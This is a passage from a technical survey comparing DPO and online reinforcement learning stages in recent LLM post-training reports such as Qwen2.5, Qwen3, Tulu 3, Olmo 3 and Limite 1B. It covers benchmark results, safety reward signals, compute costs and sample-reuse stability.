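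The online stage that followed used GRPO with a reward model trained on human and automated preferences covering qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness. The team sampled eight responses to each query from the policy and trained first on the queries whose responses varied most in score.

The developers say they used an offline stage because these tasks have standard answers but are hard for a reward model to judge. Preparing the data in advance also let them review the pairs both manually and automatically, which would be hard to do for every response during online training.

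This arrangement is consistent with the earlier experiments. The Qwen team used pass-or-fail checks to form pairs from the model's own responses for DPO, as Miao and colleagues did in their coding experiment, and used the reward model's graded scores directly in GRPO. However, the team published no ablation of the DPO stage and no run that used the same checks online.

Five months later, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) described four stages for the largest models, none of which uses DPO. The first is fine-tuning on long worked solutions. The second is GRPO on 3,995 problems with verifiers, which the team chose to be as hard as possible while still learnable. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The third stage is more fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer with or without lengthy reasoning.

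The fourth stage covers more than 20 kinds of task and uses three kinds of reward: rules, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. It trains instruction following online with rule-based rewards, whereas Qwen2.5 learned it partly from DPO pairs.

The Qwen team gives no reason for dropping DPO. Qwen3 also has a different base model and produces much longer reasoning, so its higher scores don't establish that online training used the verifiers better than DPO did. For its smaller models, the team mostly avoided the choice by using distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. This took a tenth of the GPU time of the four stages. In the second phase of distillation, the small model writes its own responses and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities on them, so it trains on fresh samples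 without a verifier.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

AI2 has kept DPO and runs it before reinforcement learning with verifiers. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a language model judged responses from a pool of models to make the preference pairs. The last stage started from the best DPO models and rewarded correct mathematics answers and responses that satisfied constraints. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 31.5% after fine-tuning, 42.0% after DPO and 43.7% after reinforcement learning. The scores were 76.2%, 84.3% and 87.6% on GSM8K, and 72.8%, 81.1% and 82.4% on IFEval. DPO therefore produced most of the improvement after fine-tuning on all three benchmarks, although the verifiers tested these same skills. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order of stages.

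*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the most detailed account. AI2 trained its reasoning model on about 200,000 DPO pairs, each with a preferred response from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, without using a verifier to decide which was better. The online stage used about 105,000 prompts and a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Programs checked mathematics answers, code and constraints, and a language model scored chat responses between 0 and 1. For code, AI2 tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed and giving a reward only when all tests passed.

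The table shows the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage. AI2 released the model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
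| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO helped most with code and chat, while reinforcement learning was far better for teaching the model to meet checkable constraints. The longer run erased DPO's entire gain on AlpacaEval. Performance had not fully levelled off when AI2 ran out of compute, so the online stage could do better than the 750-step results show.

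AI2 also tested whether the DPO stage was worth keeping by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without DPO beforehand. The first column is the average over ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| + RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
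| + DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The full sequence has the highest average, so the two stages seem to complement each other. AI2 says that reinforcement learning improves the model more after DPO, but it raised the average by 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 without it. DPO's advantage here is that it gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. Each result comes from a single evaluation run.

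A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3. Fine-tuning it only on the preferred responses, which came from the stronger model, lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The model had already learned from better examples, but it could still learn from the contrast between a preferred response and a much worse one.

This success seems to conflict with the coding experiments in which DPO did badly on other models' programs. One possible explanation is that Olmo 3 had already been fine-tuned on many solutions from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, so responses in Qwen's style were probably not unusual for it. AI2's results show that a preference stage can be useful before verifier training, but its pairs do not come from verifier scores, so the results are not evidence that such scores are best used as pairs.

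### Newer reports

Several recent reports describe no offline preference stage between fine-tuning or distillation and reinforcement learning. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) lists fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and human feedback. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that also handles images, describes distillation between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The three stages in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) are two rounds of fine-tuning and one of on-policy reinforcement learning.

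The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every prompt in the reinforcement learning data has a programmatic check, so the developers did not need a reward model, whose noise could dominate the training signal. Avoiding this noise is a reason to prefer a verifier to a learned reward, and it would apply equally to DPO on verified pairs.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a smaller project that trains models to diagram business processes, objects to DPO more directly. It argues that DPO needs paired data and does not naturally accommodate scores from quality metrics. Qwen2.5 shows that scores can be converted into pairs, at least for pass-or-fail checks.

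*Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a small mathematics model, still uses DPO. The developers distilled 5.5 million solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher, then ran 140 DPO updates of 128 pairs each on the mathematics part of AI2's strong-against-weak data. Three runs of reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong answers followed, with more fine-tuning between them. A verifier supplied the reward for the online runs but not the DPO labels.

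The table gives accuracy before and after DPO and after the first online run, with the average response length before and after DPO.

| Benchmark | Distillation | DPO | First RL run | Length, thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 24 → 33 |
| AIME 2025 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 85.6 | 28 → 36 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 70.4 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 35 → 43 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 73.0 | 38 → 45 |
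| BeyondAIME | 57.2 | 52.3 | 65.3 | 39 → 50 |
| APEX Shortlist | 23.3 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 50 → 60 |
| ArXivMath | 20.1 | 15.4 | 25.1 | 41 → 65 |

DPO raised accuracy on three benchmarks and lowered it on the four with the longest responses. The accuracy tests cut responses off at 61,440 tokens, while the length measurements allowed about twice that. After DPO, the average ArXivMath response was longer than the cut-off, so truncation probably accounts for part of the drop in accuracy. AI2 had found that the stronger model in such pairs tends to write longer responses. The DPO loss in *Limite 1B* averages over tokens to avoid favouring length, but responses still grew longer.

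The first online run raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks and made responses shorter than they had been before DPO. No run was done without DPO, so DPO's contribution to the final model is unknown.

None of these developers reports testing DPO on verifier-labelled pairs with frequent refreshes, the variant that matched GRPO in Meta's controlled experiment. They may have left it out of large pipelines because it did poorly in unpublished tests, or because GRPO was already available.

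### Safety scores

Developers who disclose a safety signal in the online stage usually describe a learned score. Harmlessness was one of the labelling criteria for Qwen2.5's reward model, so it was part of the single overall score used to train the policy. DeepSeek later described a separate safety model for R1, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The model scores one response at a time, like a toxicity classifier, and DeepSeek used its score in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

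AI2 teaches safety mainly through examples. About 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts for Olmo 3's DPO pairs came from safety datasets, and the stronger model's response was again the preferred one. The verifiers in the online stage check correctness, constraints and answer quality, not toxicity. The reasoning model's safety score still rose from 65.3 to 83.6 during that stage. But the score of AI2's 32-billion-parameter model without long reasoning fell from 92.1 after fine-tuning to 88.9 after DPO, and rose only to 89.5 during the online stage. None of these reports compares using a safety classifier's score directly with converting it into pairs.

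### The cost of generating during training

Benchmark tables omit most of the computing that fresh samples require. For Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model, AI2 used 20 eight-GPU machines to generate responses and another eight machines to train on them, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting. In one representative run, training took 125 of the 1,000 seconds in a step. AI2 estimates that generation used about five times as much computing as training for the 32B model and 14 times as much for the 7B one.

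DPO used far less compute than reinforcement learning. A full sweep of learning rates for the 32B model took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, so a single run used at most 1,152 GPU-hours. Extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate the preference pairs, but other models generated those once and AI2 could reuse them for every run in the sweep.

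Long reasoning increases the time machines spend waiting because responses differ so much in length. Olmo 3's responses averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. If every machine had waited for the longest response in its batch, up to 54% of the generation capacity would have been idle. AI2 instead started a new response whenever one finished and loaded new weights without stopping generation. These changes and better scheduling raised output from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second in a benchmark on two machines. Because the weights can change partway through a response, one response can contain text from several versions of the policy, so this online training is not strictly on-policy.

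Tied scores increase the amount of sampling needed. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), DAPO's dynamic sampling needed roughly three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. Before training the 7B model, AI2 sampled eight responses per prompt and removed prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. To save time, it reused the 7B model's filtered prompts for the 32B model, so some were probably too easy.

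Running the verifier can also slow training. Some coding problems include large tests designed to catch slow programs, and running them can take hundreds of megabytes of memory for a single program. AI2 ran these tests on a cloud service so that training would not have to wait. When training uses stored data, slow tests delay only the preparation of the dataset. The Qwen2.5 team found that reinforcement learning on very long prompts took a lot of computation and that suitable reward models were scarce. It therefore used only short prompts for reinforcement learning, and reports that the model still improved on long ones.

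### Reusing samples without losing stability

*Limite 1B* describes an attempt to get more training out of each batch of responses, because generating a batch takes a lot of compute. In the first online run, the policy was updated 19 times per batch on average, at about 15 times the usual learning rate. New responses were generated while training continued on the previous batch, so the policy could be nearly 40 updates ahead of the model that had generated its training data. Masking tokens whose probabilities had drifted too far kept training stable for a while, but the reward collapsed after the checkpoint at update 213.

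For the second run, they halved the number of updates per batch to nine, but the reward still collapsed after update 179, and accuracy was almost unchanged from the first run. They then fine-tuned on targeted problems and averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which gave them a better starting point for the third run. These failures are useful evidence because reports often omit them. However, they don't establish a general limit on the age of samples, since the high learning rate may have contributed just as much to the failures.

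In their third run, the developers also used old responses to train a critic, which, like the second network in PPO, predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. They trained it for 225 updates on responses saved from earlier policies while the current policy was still generating new ones, then for 276 updates on the new ones. Qwen2.5's developers likewise added their DPO pairs to the training data for the reward model, which scores new responses.
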